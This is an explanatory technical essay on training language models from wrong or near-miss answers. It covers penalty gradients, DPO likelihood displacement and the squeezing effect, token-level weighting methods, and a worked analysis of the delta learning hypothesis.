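Their analysis of a single training step shows why. Suppose a wrong solution contains the token "6", to which the model gave a probability of 0.6, while "7" had 0.3 and "2" had 0.1. The model computes these probabilities from a raw score for each token. If $\pi_y$ is the probability of the penalised token and $\pi_v$ that of another token, the penalty changes their scores in proportion to

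$$-\pi_y(1-\pi_y) \quad \text{and} \quad +\pi_v\,\pi_y.$$

Here that means −0.24 for "6", +0.18 for "7" and +0.06 for "2". The alternatives gain in proportion to the probabilities the model already gave them. This works well if "7" is correct. But if the correct token had a probability of 0.001, it would gain only 0.0006, and nearly all the increase would go to other wrong tokens. This happens because a penalty doesn't identify the correct token, so the model's existing probabilities determine how much each alternative gains.

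*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on tasks that models already do fairly well and on tasks they almost always fail, including a set of logic puzzles called SynLogic.

| | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B, maths | Llama-3.1-8B, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8% | 1.5% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Right and wrong attempts | 71.0% | 42.6% | 38.6% | 21.0% |
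| Right attempts only | 70.3% | 24.8% | 35.7% | 13.0% |
| Wrong attempts only | 68.7% | 1.5% | 36.9% | 0.0% |

On the puzzles, wrong attempts alone taught the models nothing, even though there were plenty of them. As with the birthdays, ruling out one wrong answer left too many others. Right attempts were rare but far more useful. Adding wrong attempts to right ones raised Qwen's score from 24.8% to 42.6%, so wrong attempts may become useful once the model has some idea of what a right answer looks like.

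Wu and colleagues count maths as an unfamiliar task for Llama, but training on wrong attempts alone gave it most of the gain from full training. They may have set the threshold for a familiar task too high, since Llama could already solve about a third of the problems.

Qwen's maths results also need some caution because Qwen2.5-7B has probably seen many MATH500 problems before. Given the first 60% of a problem, it completed the text word for word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama. Wu and colleagues argue that ability matters more than leaked test questions, because models also improved from noisy rewards on tasks with no sign of leakage. Still, some of the knowledge that penalties bring out in Qwen could be memorised answers.

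*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results with other models. Training a maths version of Qwen2.5-7B on only right or only wrong attempts helped, but less than training it on both. A model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions got worse when trained on either kind alone. Qwen3-8B-Base, trained only on wrong attempts, eventually produced garbled text, because the penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones replaced them. When trained only on right attempts, the same model began to guess answers without working them out. Zhu and colleagues had also seen performance fall after several hundred steps of training with penalties alone, and avoided this by including right attempts at a tenth of the weight.

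Part of the difficulty is that these methods penalise a whole attempt when only some of it is wrong. *InT* (2026) reports that failed attempts often begin with many correct steps, and that they run 10,000 to 15,000 tokens longer than successful ones. A single penalty applied to all those tokens gives the model little information about where the error is.

Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, try to locate bad reasoning without an answer key. Their model first solves a problem, then writes an instruction that would make it reason badly on that problem, for example by being careless. For each token in the solution, the method compares the token's probability with and without the bad instruction. If the instruction raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.5, training penalises the token with a weight of 0.2. A comma whose probability stays at 0.98 gets no penalty, so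 the model doesn't unlearn punctuation.

This method raised average scores across seven maths benchmarks by 2.3 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 7.5 for one with 4 billion and 6.0 for one with 8 billion. It doesn't check whether a penalised token was a mistake, so it may discourage a careless style more than particular errors. Pei and colleagues measured these gains in Qwen3 models with the reasoning mode switched off, where Zhu and colleagues had already found a great deal of unused ability.

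## What a preference loss does when two answers are nearly identical

Pairing a correct solution with a near miss may help show a model where a failed attempt went wrong, because the two differ only from the mistake onwards. DPO benefits from this similarity up to the point where the answers diverge. After that point, the similarity can disrupt training and sometimes make the correct answer itself less likely.

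### Where the update begins

For one pair, the DPO loss is −log σ(βΔ), where Δ stands for h(y_w) − h(y_l). A training step moves the model's parameters a little way against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and the frozen copy never changes, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

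The factor σ(−βΔ) is the weight that starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair. Each log-probability is a sum over tokens, so the bracket is equal to

$$\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid x, w_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(l_t \mid x, l_{<t}),$$

where $w_t$ and $l_t$ are the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. If both answers open with the same twenty tokens, the first twenty terms of the two sums are identical and cancel. The update begins at the first token that differs.

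Winston's program had to pair up blocks before it could ignore what two scenes had in common, whereas DPO ignores a shared opening automatically. But Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAB-PO* that if the model gives a token in that opening low probability, DPO on the pair does nothing to help, while SFT on the chosen answer would.

Take the equation 3(x − 2) = 12 again, with the correct solution as the chosen answer and the near miss as the rejected one.

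| Chosen | Rejected | Effect of a DPO step |
|---|---|---|
| 3x − | 3x − | None, because the terms cancel |
| 6 | 2 | Pushes "6" up and "2" down |
| = 12, then 3x = | = 12, then 3x = | Pushes these tokens up after "6" and down after "2" |
| 18 | 14 | Pushes "18" up and "14" down |
| then x = | then x = | Pushes these tokens up in one solution and down in the other |
| 6 | 14/3 | Pushes "6" up and "14/3" down |

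Only the "2" is a mistake. The next two steps, 3x = 14 and x = 14/3, follow correctly from 3x − 2 = 12, so training discourages them along with the error.

The loss pushes on each token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so it pushes less on tokens the model is confident in. If the model gives "2" and "14" in the rejected answer probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the downward pushes are 0.4 and 0.1, so the real mistake, "2", gets most of the correction at first. But the push on "14" grows as the token becomes less likely, reaching 0.5 when its probability has fallen to 0.5. Meanwhile, the pushes on the chosen answer fade as its tokens become more likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) similarly concludes that the rejected answer can come to dominate the training.

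The weight in front of the bracket should eventually stop this, but it shrinks slowly. With β at 0.1, it is still 0.27 when Δ reaches 10.

### How a correct answer becomes less likely

In 2024, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues worked out in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* what one DPO step does to each answer separately. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Then, for a small step,

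$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\,(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\,(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2),$$

where *C* is a positive number and $g_w \cdot g_l$ is large when the gradients are long and point the same way. Suppose that $\|g_w\|^2$ is 4, $g_w \cdot g_l$ is 5 and $\|g_l\|^2$ is 9. The chosen answer's log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected answer's by −4, in units of *C*. The gap between them has widened by 3, so the loss has gone down, but the correct answer is less likely than before. This is likelihood displacement.

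Near misses are prone to this problem because they share tokens with the correct solution after the mistake. Suppose the model gives "12" a probability of 0.95 in the correct solution and 0.80 in the near miss, where the slip has made it less sure. Training pushes the score for "12" up by 0.05 in the correct solution and down by 0.20 in the near miss. The text before "12" is almost the same in both, so a change made for one largely carries over to the other. If it carries over completely, the score for "12" falls by 0.15 in both. Each further shared token can add a drop of its own. If the model is equally sure of a token in both solutions, the pushes cancel.

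Yuan and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, a very small language model, by training it to label the sentiment of short messages. When the two answers were "Positive." and "Negative.", the correct one became more likely. When both continued with the word "sentiment", the correct one became less likely, and its probability fell further when both ended with "sentiment based on my judgement". This pattern matches the prediction, but their own inequality implied that the correct answer should have become more likely in all three cases. They suspect the small-step approximation was too loose.

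Earlier in 2024, Arka Pal and colleagues had reported that chosen answers lose probability during DPO when the two answers in each pair differ by only a few edits. Yuan and colleagues adopted the earlier paper's assumption that the tokens both answers share after an edit are more likely in the chosen answer.

### Similar to the model

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that displacement can happen even when the two answers share no ending and are each only one token long. They trained models on a single prompt to prefer one single-word answer over another. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe",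 "No" and "Never" gained.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's internal state is a single number, and each word's score is the state multiplied by a fixed value that is higher for words that express stronger negation: 1 for "No", 1.5 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the state in the direction 1 − 1.5, which is negative. Moving it by −0.5 changes the score of "No" by −0.5, of "Never" by −0.75 and of "Yes" by +0.5. "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained on both because the update favours words that express less negation.

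Yuan and colleagues had proved that a one-token chosen answer always gains probability, but they held the model's internal state fixed. Razin and colleagues let that state change, as it does in ordinary training.

For longer answers, they derived a measure of how similar two answers are to the model. At each position the model computes a vector, called a hidden embedding, from the text so far. Let $H_w$ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen answer and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

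$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

This has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition but uses hidden embeddings instead of gradients, and computing it takes only one pass through the data.

In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues ranked the preference pairs in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, by CHES score. They took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a separate copy of each model on each group. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen answers lost, without exception. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen answers gained probability. Results were similar on a second dataset.

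They also ranked the pairs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, but this did not predict displacement. This finding may be compatible with Pal and colleagues' result, despite the apparent contradiction. Ordinary datasets contain few pairs that differ by a word or two, so even the closest group in UltraFeedback may not have been very close.

The formula also shows that the worst pairs need not be near misses. Two identical answers score exactly zero because $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the same. A pair scores well above zero when $H_l$ has a much larger norm than $H_w$, which tends to happen when the rejected answer contains more tokens. Razin and colleagues found that the rejected answer was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs.

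Displacement is not always harmful, since the probability may go to answers that are just as good. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves how well models follow instructions, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. But the damage was serious when they trained models to refuse unsafe requests. On the requests used for training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% before DPO to 33.4% after it, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals.

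Those pairs differ from near misses because two refusals mean nearly the same thing, so the model has little to learn from preferring one. The two solutions of the equation share most of their text, but one is right and the other is wrong. Training on "No" and "Never" is more like training on two refusals than on the two solutions.

### Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked many answers during DPO and found that all of them were becoming less likely, including ones similar to the chosen answer. They explain where the probability went by what they call the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of one token, most of the freed probability goes to whichever other token was already the most likely, and unlikely tokens can lose probability too.

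The effect is strongest when the penalised token was unlikely to begin with. Suppose that after "3x −" a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to the slip "2", 0.06 to the correct "6", 0.03 to "5" and 0.01 to "8". The next table shows the result of one large training step that only penalises a token.

| Token | Before | After penalising "8" | After penalising "2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the slip) | 0.900 | 0.957 | 0.886 |
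| 6 (correct) | 0.060 | 0.028 | 0.069 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
| 8 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Penalising the unlikely "8" more than halves the probability of the correct token and makes the slip more likely, whereas penalising the slip slightly raises the correct token's probability. This is another reason plausible wrong answers make better training material than implausible ones. It also explains part of the advantage of training on the model's own answers, to which it tends to assign high probability.

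*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, also attributes the squeezing effect to rejected answers that are too easy to tell apart from good ones. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (ICLR) traces the effect to penalties that make errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply.

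At the token where a near miss goes wrong, the squeeze disappears if we consider only the raw scores. Raising "6" lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its probability, and lowering "2" raises every other token in the same proportion. These side effects cancel, so "6" ends up higher, "2" ends up lower, and "5" and "8" don't change. This happens only because both solutions have the same text up to that point. If the answers had nothing in common, the reward and the penalty would apply in different contexts, and nothing would offset the penalty's effect on the other tokens.

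So for DPO, the similarity between the two answers helps before and at the mistake but hurts after it. Winston's program avoids this problem because it changes its model only where two descriptions differ. DPO doesn't compare the answers this way, so once the preceding text differs, it treats an identical "=" in the two solutions as two separate events, one to encourage and one to discourage.

Even when a pair ends at the mistake, training on it could make some other digit more likely than either "6" or "2", as with "No" and "Never". The scores for the two digits depend on a shared internal state, which training changes, and a model may represent the digits in similar ways.

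### Protecting the chosen answer

The most direct remedy is to add a term to the loss that rewards the model for giving the chosen answer a high probability. Pal and colleagues' method, DPOP, behaves like DPO but adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was in the frozen copy. Others add the SFT loss. When Yuan and colleagues trained models to summarise forum posts, the chosen summaries became more likely under each of the methods with such a term, and less likely under plain DPO.

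Yuan and colleagues also suggest rescaling $g_w$ and $g_l$ to the same length before subtracting. The change in the chosen answer's probability is then proportional to one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. This can't be negative, so a small enough step never lowers the probability. But for a near miss, the gradients can point in nearly the same direction, and then the probability hardly rises.

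More recently, *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities collapse. Adding a regularisation term aimed at such tokens kept the chosen answers about as likely throughout DPO as they had been at the start. The DPO loss is derived from a penalty for drifting away from the frozen copy, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes that penalty instead.

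Fodeh and colleagues ran the most relevant test for near misses, because their pairs are nearly identical by design. Their models read a text and produce a structured record of its contents, such as the scientific terms it mentions and how they are related. They usually made a rejected record by changing one thing in the correct one, such as swapping a label for one the model often confused with it. Only 13% to 20% of the tokens in a correct record determine whether it is right. The rest are mostly brackets, commas and field names.

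The paper's own method, TAB-PO, adds an SFT term that applies only to tokens of the chosen answer that the model is unsure of. In the main set-up, these are tokens with a probability below 0.87. The table gives the average change in F1 score from SFT, calculated from the paper's results for six models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. F1 scores run from 0 to 100 and fall if a model misses correct items or adds wrong ones.

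| Method | Labels in patient messages | Relations in scientific texts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| DPOP | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| TI-DPO, which weights tokens by importance | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| TAB-PO | +4.5 | +7.9 |

Plain DPO on near misses had almost no effect on average, and lowered the smallest model's score on patient messages by 5.1 points. This is fairly strong evidence that near misses are not enough by themselves, even when they reproduce the model's own typical mistakes.

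TAB-PO's gains are much larger, but they may not come from the near misses. The added term trains the model further on correct answers, concentrating on the hardest tokens. Fodeh and colleagues varied the term's strength and threshold and the way they made the rejected records, but their ablations don't include a model trained on the added term alone. Two or three rejected records per text worked better than one, but this could be due to either the extra errors or the extra training on the correct record, which each added pair repeats.

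One of their results doesn't fit the idea that the added term simply protects correct tokens. When they lowered the threshold from 0.87 to 0.25, so that the term applied to far fewer tokens, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 61.6 on the patient messages, below the 74.8 for plain DPO, which has no protection.

### Filtering out similar pairs

Razin and colleagues tried to remove the pairs that cause displacement by keeping only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES. Training with DPO on those pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more brought the problem back.

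Filtering suits pairs of refusals because a model can learn little from them, but it is less attractive for near misses. A near miss that shares nearly all of its text with the chosen answer should have a CHES score close to zero, whereas the pairs that survive such a strict filter probably have strongly negative ones. The filter would therefore tend to remove the pairs that Winston would have picked.

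### Marking where the answer goes wrong

If the tokens after the mistake cause the trouble, another option is to leave them out. Step-DPO, which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2024, finds the first wrong step in a solution and compares it with a correct step that continues from the same point. *GAW-PO* (2026) describes this as a move from judging tokens to judging steps. For the equation, the shared opening would become part of the prompt, and the pair would be "3x − 6 = 12" against "3x − 2 = 12". Training would no longer discourage the model from concluding that 3x = 14 from 3x − 2 = 12. Setlur and colleagues' most useful pairs follow much the same idea, as they were built around the step at which a solution became unrecoverable.

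Finding the wrong step is easy for a linear equation but may be very hard for a long proof. Several methods avoid this by weighting tokens automatically:

- *GAW-PO* compares each token with the tokens of the other answer and gives less weight to those with a close match. Its evaluation covers eleven benchmarks in maths, reasoning, code and question answering, while most earlier token-level methods had narrower tests.
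- *TD-DPO* (2026), designed for conversations that support autistic people, builds pairs that differ in only a few key tokens and gives separate weights to the shared and differing ones.
- *ConfPO* (2025) trains only on tokens that it selects using the model's own confidence.
- Jiang (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, has a language model edit the losing answer into a better one that stays close to it, then gives extra weight to the tokens that changed.

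However, none of these weights reliably identifies the mistake. Comparing the two solutions to the equation picks out the correct deductions "14" and "14/3" as well as the mistaken "2". Matching by similarity could even hide the mistake, since a method that treats "2" as a close match for "6" would give little weight to the token that matters most. Confidence is an imperfect guide too, because it can be high for a mistaken token.

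The same problem arises in reinforcement learning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends Ren and Sutherland's analysis to GRPO, which scores each attempt against its group's average, and derives a score for spotting harmful tokens before the update.

### Chains of small rewrites

People can also mark the faults themselves. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted passages they disliked in long answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and explained why. The same model then rewrote those passages one at a time, from left to right. An answer with five disliked passages produced six successive versions, each differing from the previous one by one rewritten passage.

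They got 1,303 such steps from 277 annotated answers. They trained the model on several kinds of pair and had people compare the resulting models' answers on 40 new prompts. A judge based on GPT-4 compared answers on 138 prompts. The table gives Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

| Training data | Human judges | GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|
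| None (original model) | 1383 | 1355 |
| SFT on the final versions | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary pairs of two separate answers | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original against first repair | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original against final version | 1612 | 1617 |
| 277 single repairs from anywhere in the chains | 1620 | 1602 |
| All 1,303 single repairs | 1634 | 1629 |

Training on all the single repairs beat training on ordinary pairs by a margin among human judges equivalent to winning about 73% of comparisons. Annotation took only 9% longer than choosing the better of two answers. The comparison slightly favours the repairs, because every model trained on rewrites had first gone through SFT on the final versions and the model trained on ordinary pairs had not.

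Single repairs had a much weaker advantage over full rewrites. With equal numbers of pairs, human judges rated single repairs 8 points higher than full rewrites, but the GPT-4 judge rated them 15 points lower. When all the repairs were used, both the human judges and GPT-4 rated them higher, but CH-Wang and colleagues did not find the difference statistically significant. Isolating one fault at a time, as Winston did, therefore brought no clear benefit over fixing everything at once.

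Training on repairs to the first disliked passage worked less well than training on repairs from anywhere in the chain, although both kinds of pair isolate one fault. The first repairs always come early in an answer, so they may teach the model less about faults that tend to come later. The chosen answers in these pairs also still contain all the other faults, while later steps in a chain end with better answers.

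The choice of loss also mattered. Plain DPO on the single repairs could make the model degenerate catastrophically, which is consistent with the work on displacement. For every kind of rewritten pair, the loss that did best on validation data was APO-down, a variant of DPO designed to lower the probability of both answers, the rejected one more than the chosen one. Whether a fall in the chosen answer's probability does harm evidently depends on where that probability goes, and here the chosen answers were often not the best the model could give.

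The most informative comparison for wrong examples is between SFT on the final versions and preference training that pairs those same versions with the originals. SFT barely changed the model's score, which was 1383 before and 1377 after. Adding the originals as rejected answers raised it to 1612, so that model would beat the SFT model about 80% of the time. The two methods also use different losses, and the model had written the final versions itself, which may have left SFT with little to change. But this is closer to a direct test than the Olmo 3 result, and it suggests that the worse answers taught the model something the better ones did not.

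Most of the single repairs also turn one flawed answer into another. Only the last step in each chain produces an answer that addresses every complaint, so by the annotators' standards about 1,026 of the 1,303 chosen answers were still flawed.

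## When a ranking of two wrong answers points toward the right one

CH-Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a ranking of two flawed answers can contain information about answers better than both. This depends largely on whether getting part of a task right makes an answer better.

### Two requirements

Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts a list of numbers and removes duplicates. For the list 3, 1, 3, the right output is 1, 3. The table shows four programs' outputs and two ways of grading them.

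| Output for 3, 1, 3 | One point per requirement | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 3 (does neither) | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 3 (only sorts) | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 1 (only removes duplicates) | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3 (does both) | 2 | 1 |

If the grader gives one point for sorting and one for removing duplicates, the program that only sorts beats the one that does neither. The two differ only in sorting, so the ranking shows that sorting counts. The program that only removes duplicates also beats the one that does neither, so removing duplicates counts too. A learner who sees both rankings can work out that a program should do both, even though neither pair includes a program that does.

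If the grader accepts only 1, 3, the first three programs tie, so the learner can't tell from any pair of them which requirement counts, or that there are two. Only a pair that includes the correct program has one program that ranks above the other.

Two standard problems from research on search algorithms show when ranking wrong answers helps. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017) describes OneMax, which scores a string of zeros and ones by counting the ones, and a needle-in-a-haystack function, where sampling wrong strings gives no information about where the right one is. If an answer's score is the number of yes-or-no requirements it meets out of 20, a learner can change one part at a time, keep whichever version ranks higher, and finish after 20 comparisons. With a needle-in-a-haystack score, it may have to try all 2²⁰ combinations, about a million.

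*Ranking-Based Black-Box Complexity* (2011) proves that for OneMax, a learner that sees only rankings needs at most a constant factor more tries than one that sees exact scores. Preference pairs also leave out absolute scores, but a model trained on a fixed set of pairs can't choose which answers to compare, as the learner in the proof can.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, analysed what rankings reveal when the reward is a weighted sum of features. If attempt *A* ranks above attempt *B*, the unknown weights *w* must satisfy

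$$w \cdot (\Phi_A - \Phi_B) > 0,$$

where $\Phi_A$ and $\Phi_B$ record how much of each feature the two attempts contain. Each ranking therefore rules out every set of weights on one side of a plane, whether the attempts were good or terrible. If each ranking cut the remaining possibilities at random, seven would remove about 99% of them. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can arrange such random cuts in practice.

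They also proved that a learner is sure to outperform its demonstrator if the demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance by more than the learner's own errors. Those errors are mistakes about the reward and failures to act as the best policy would. An earlier method of this kind, T-REX, often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration it learned from, according to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). Those tasks were simulated robots and Atari games, where the program could practise as much as needed once it had learned the reward. On a frontier task, a model might learn the reward exactly and still be unable to do the task.

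Many real tasks fall between the two columns of the table. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found that a model became slightly better at maths after training on pairs in which both final answers were wrong. This suggests that failed solutions differ in quality, although pairs that ranked a wrong answer above a right one helped too. A checker that grades only final answers misses these differences. In the reinforcement learning runs that *Don't Waste Mistakes* describes, the model made 16 attempts at each problem. All 16 were wrong for nearly 45% of the problems early in training, and still for about 35% by the end.

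### Progress in the wrong direction

A ranking can also be both informative and misleading. Suppose the sorting program has to handle lists of up to a million numbers. One model writes a tidy program that tries every ordering until it finds one that is sorted. This works for ten numbers, which have about 3.6 million orderings, but twenty numbers have more than two quintillion. Another model starts writing a program that splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. That method would work, but the program is unfinished and crashes on every list.

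A grader who counts passed tests will prefer the first program, because it passes the tests with short lists. Training on this pair rightly encourages the model to finish its programs, but it also encourages the hopeless approach of trying every ordering. In Bundy and colleagues' terms this is a far miss, since the programs differ in both approach and completeness and the ranking doesn't show which difference led to the preference. A pair that differed only in completeness would avoid this problem. So would a pair that differed only in approach, but then the grader would have to know which approach can succeed.

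Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued in *Abandoning Objectives* that a measure of progress can prevent a search from reaching its goal. In the standard example, a program that rewards robots for getting closer to the exit of a maze will favour one stuck in a dead end beside the exit over one walking away from it along the only open route. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) points out that the intermediate steps toward a solution often don't improve the score and may lower it.

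Reinforcement learning with graded scores can have the same trouble. If four wrong attempts score −1, −3, −3 and −3, the first beats the group's average of −2.5, so GRPO makes it more likely. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider this a flaw and replace the average with a minimum passing score whenever the average is lower. With a passing score of 0, training makes all four attempts less likely, with the strongest push against the worst three. They trained models to grade pairs of solutions. With their method, models trained on code did better on maths than those trained with GRPO, and models trained on maths did better on code.

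Whether GRPO's behaviour is a flaw depends on the task. If partial improvements add up to a correct answer, the attempt that scored −1 may be a step toward it, and encouraging that attempt makes sense. But encouraging it does harm if it is only a neater version of an approach that can't work, and we can't tell which is the case from the scores alone.

### Two weak teachers and a stronger student

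Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis requires more than an informative ranking, because the student already gives better answers than the two it learns from. They proved that a student can still improve this way in logistic regression, one of the simplest learning models.

The student receives *d* numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is at least zero. The true rule works the same way with different weights. One can picture each set of weights as an arrow in *d*-dimensional space. The inputs are random and spread evenly in every direction, so the student's accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the true one. Accuracy is 100% at 0°, 80% at 36° and 50% (chance) at 90°. The similarity α is the cosine of this angle.

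The two teachers are arrows as well. For each input, the better teacher's answer is the chosen one and the weaker teacher's is the rejected one. Training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, without DPO's frozen copy or its shrinking weight. When the teachers agree, the two changes cancel. Averaged over all inputs, Geng and colleagues show, the student moves in the direction

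$$v_\Delta = \theta_c - \theta_r,$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the arrows of the better and the weaker teacher, scaled to length 1. The part of this direction that points along the true arrow is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, the difference between the teachers' similarities. It is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better one, even if both are poor.

The rest of $v_\Delta$ points sideways, at right angles to the truth, and may push the student further into mistakes it already makes. Training helps at first only if

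$$\underbrace{(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)}_{\text{signal}} \;>\; \underbrace{\alpha_0\,(e_0 \cdot e_\Delta)}_{\text{interference}}.$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the student's similarity to the truth, $e_0$ is the sideways part of the student's arrow (its error), and $e_\Delta$ is the sideways part of $v_\Delta$. The interference is large when the better teacher leans further in the direction of the student's error than the weaker teacher does.

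The theorem shows that a student can learn from unreliable rankings of right and wrong answers, even when the student is more accurate than either teacher. This is slightly different from learning from two wrong answers. The only possible answers are "yes" and "no", so two wrong answers are identical and the student learns nothing from them. Whenever the teachers disagree, one of them is right. Brown and colleagues' argument about weighted features better supports the claim that a student can learn from two wrong answers.

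### How many dimensions are enough?

Geng and colleagues then ask how often the condition holds if the teachers are random. They fix each teacher's accuracy and let its errors point in any direction with equal probability. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so the interference is close to zero. For a student arrow of length 1, the condition holds with probability at least 1 − δ once *d* exceeds

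$$d^* = 1 + 2\ln(4/\delta)\,\Big(\frac{\alpha_0\,(s_c + s_r)}{S}\Big)^2.$$

Here $S$ is the signal, the left side of the condition above, and $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the lengths of the two teachers' sideways parts. A teacher with similarity α has a sideways part of length $\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$.

If a student is 80% accurate and its teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, their similarities to the truth are 0.809, 0.588 and 0.309. For a failure probability of 0.1, the first factor is 2 ln 40 ≈ 7.38. The fraction is 0.809 × (0.809 + 0.951) divided by 0.279 × 0.345, or about 14.8. Squaring it and multiplying by 7.38 gives a threshold of about 1,600 dimensions. Geng and colleagues say that more than 2,000 are enough, which is consistent with this threshold.

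The threshold depends heavily on the gap in accuracy between the teachers. If the better teacher is only 61% accurate, the threshold rises to about 164,000 dimensions, which is still small compared with the billions of parameters in a language model. The formula is also conservative, because it uses a bound on the spread of the interference. Calculating the spread directly shows that about 65 dimensions are enough in the original example.

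With random teachers at 70% and 60%, the two disagree on about 44% of inputs, and the better one is right in only 61% of those cases. Surprisingly, an 80% accurate student can still gain from such labels, but only slightly. If the interference is exactly zero, stopping at the best point raises the student's accuracy from 80% to about 80.2%. Training about twice as far removes the gain, and training forever would leave the student 57% accurate, because its arrow would point along $v_\Delta$. Geng and colleagues report much larger gains for language models, and they note that training those is more complex than logistic regression. The theorem shows that delta learning is possible, but it probably doesn't explain most of what happens in practice.

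### A student that gets worse

The condition can fail even when the better teacher really is better. In this example, each arrow has one part along the truth, one along the student's error and one along an unrelated error.

| | Truth | Student's error | Unrelated error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 79.5% |
| Better teacher | 0.5 | 0 | 0.866 | 66.7% |
| Weaker teacher | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.866 | 63.1% |

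The teachers' similarities to the truth differ by 0.1, so the signal is 0.1 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.036. The better teacher leans 0.3 further in the direction of the student's error, so the interference is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.144. That is four times the signal, so the condition fails. Adding the whole difference between the teachers to the student's arrow moves it to (0.9, 0.9, 0), at 45° to the truth, and lowers the student's accuracy to 75%. More data would not help, because the average update points the wrong way.

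In this example, the better teacher doesn't make the student's error at all. The weaker teacher errs in the opposite direction from the student, so moving away from it makes the student's error larger. The teachers also share a large error, which does no harm because it cancels when one arrow is subtracted from the other.

For this student, the better teacher could lean at most 0.075 further toward the student's error before training became harmful. For a student with a similarity of 0.95 (about 90% accuracy), the limit would be 0.033. So with the same pair of teachers, the limit is lower for a better student.

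### Why teachers might share the student's errors

The theorem's random teachers make errors unrelated to the student's, but language models' errors are probably related. Developers train them on much of the same text, so a misconception that is common on the web can end up in all of them. Many models also have similar architectures, and some learn from other models' answers. A tempting wrong answer may therefore mislead a large model and a small one for the same reason.

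There is some direct evidence that models share errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that models asked to estimate quantities tend to miss in the same direction on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models' errors overlap more when both models are accurate or come from the same developer.

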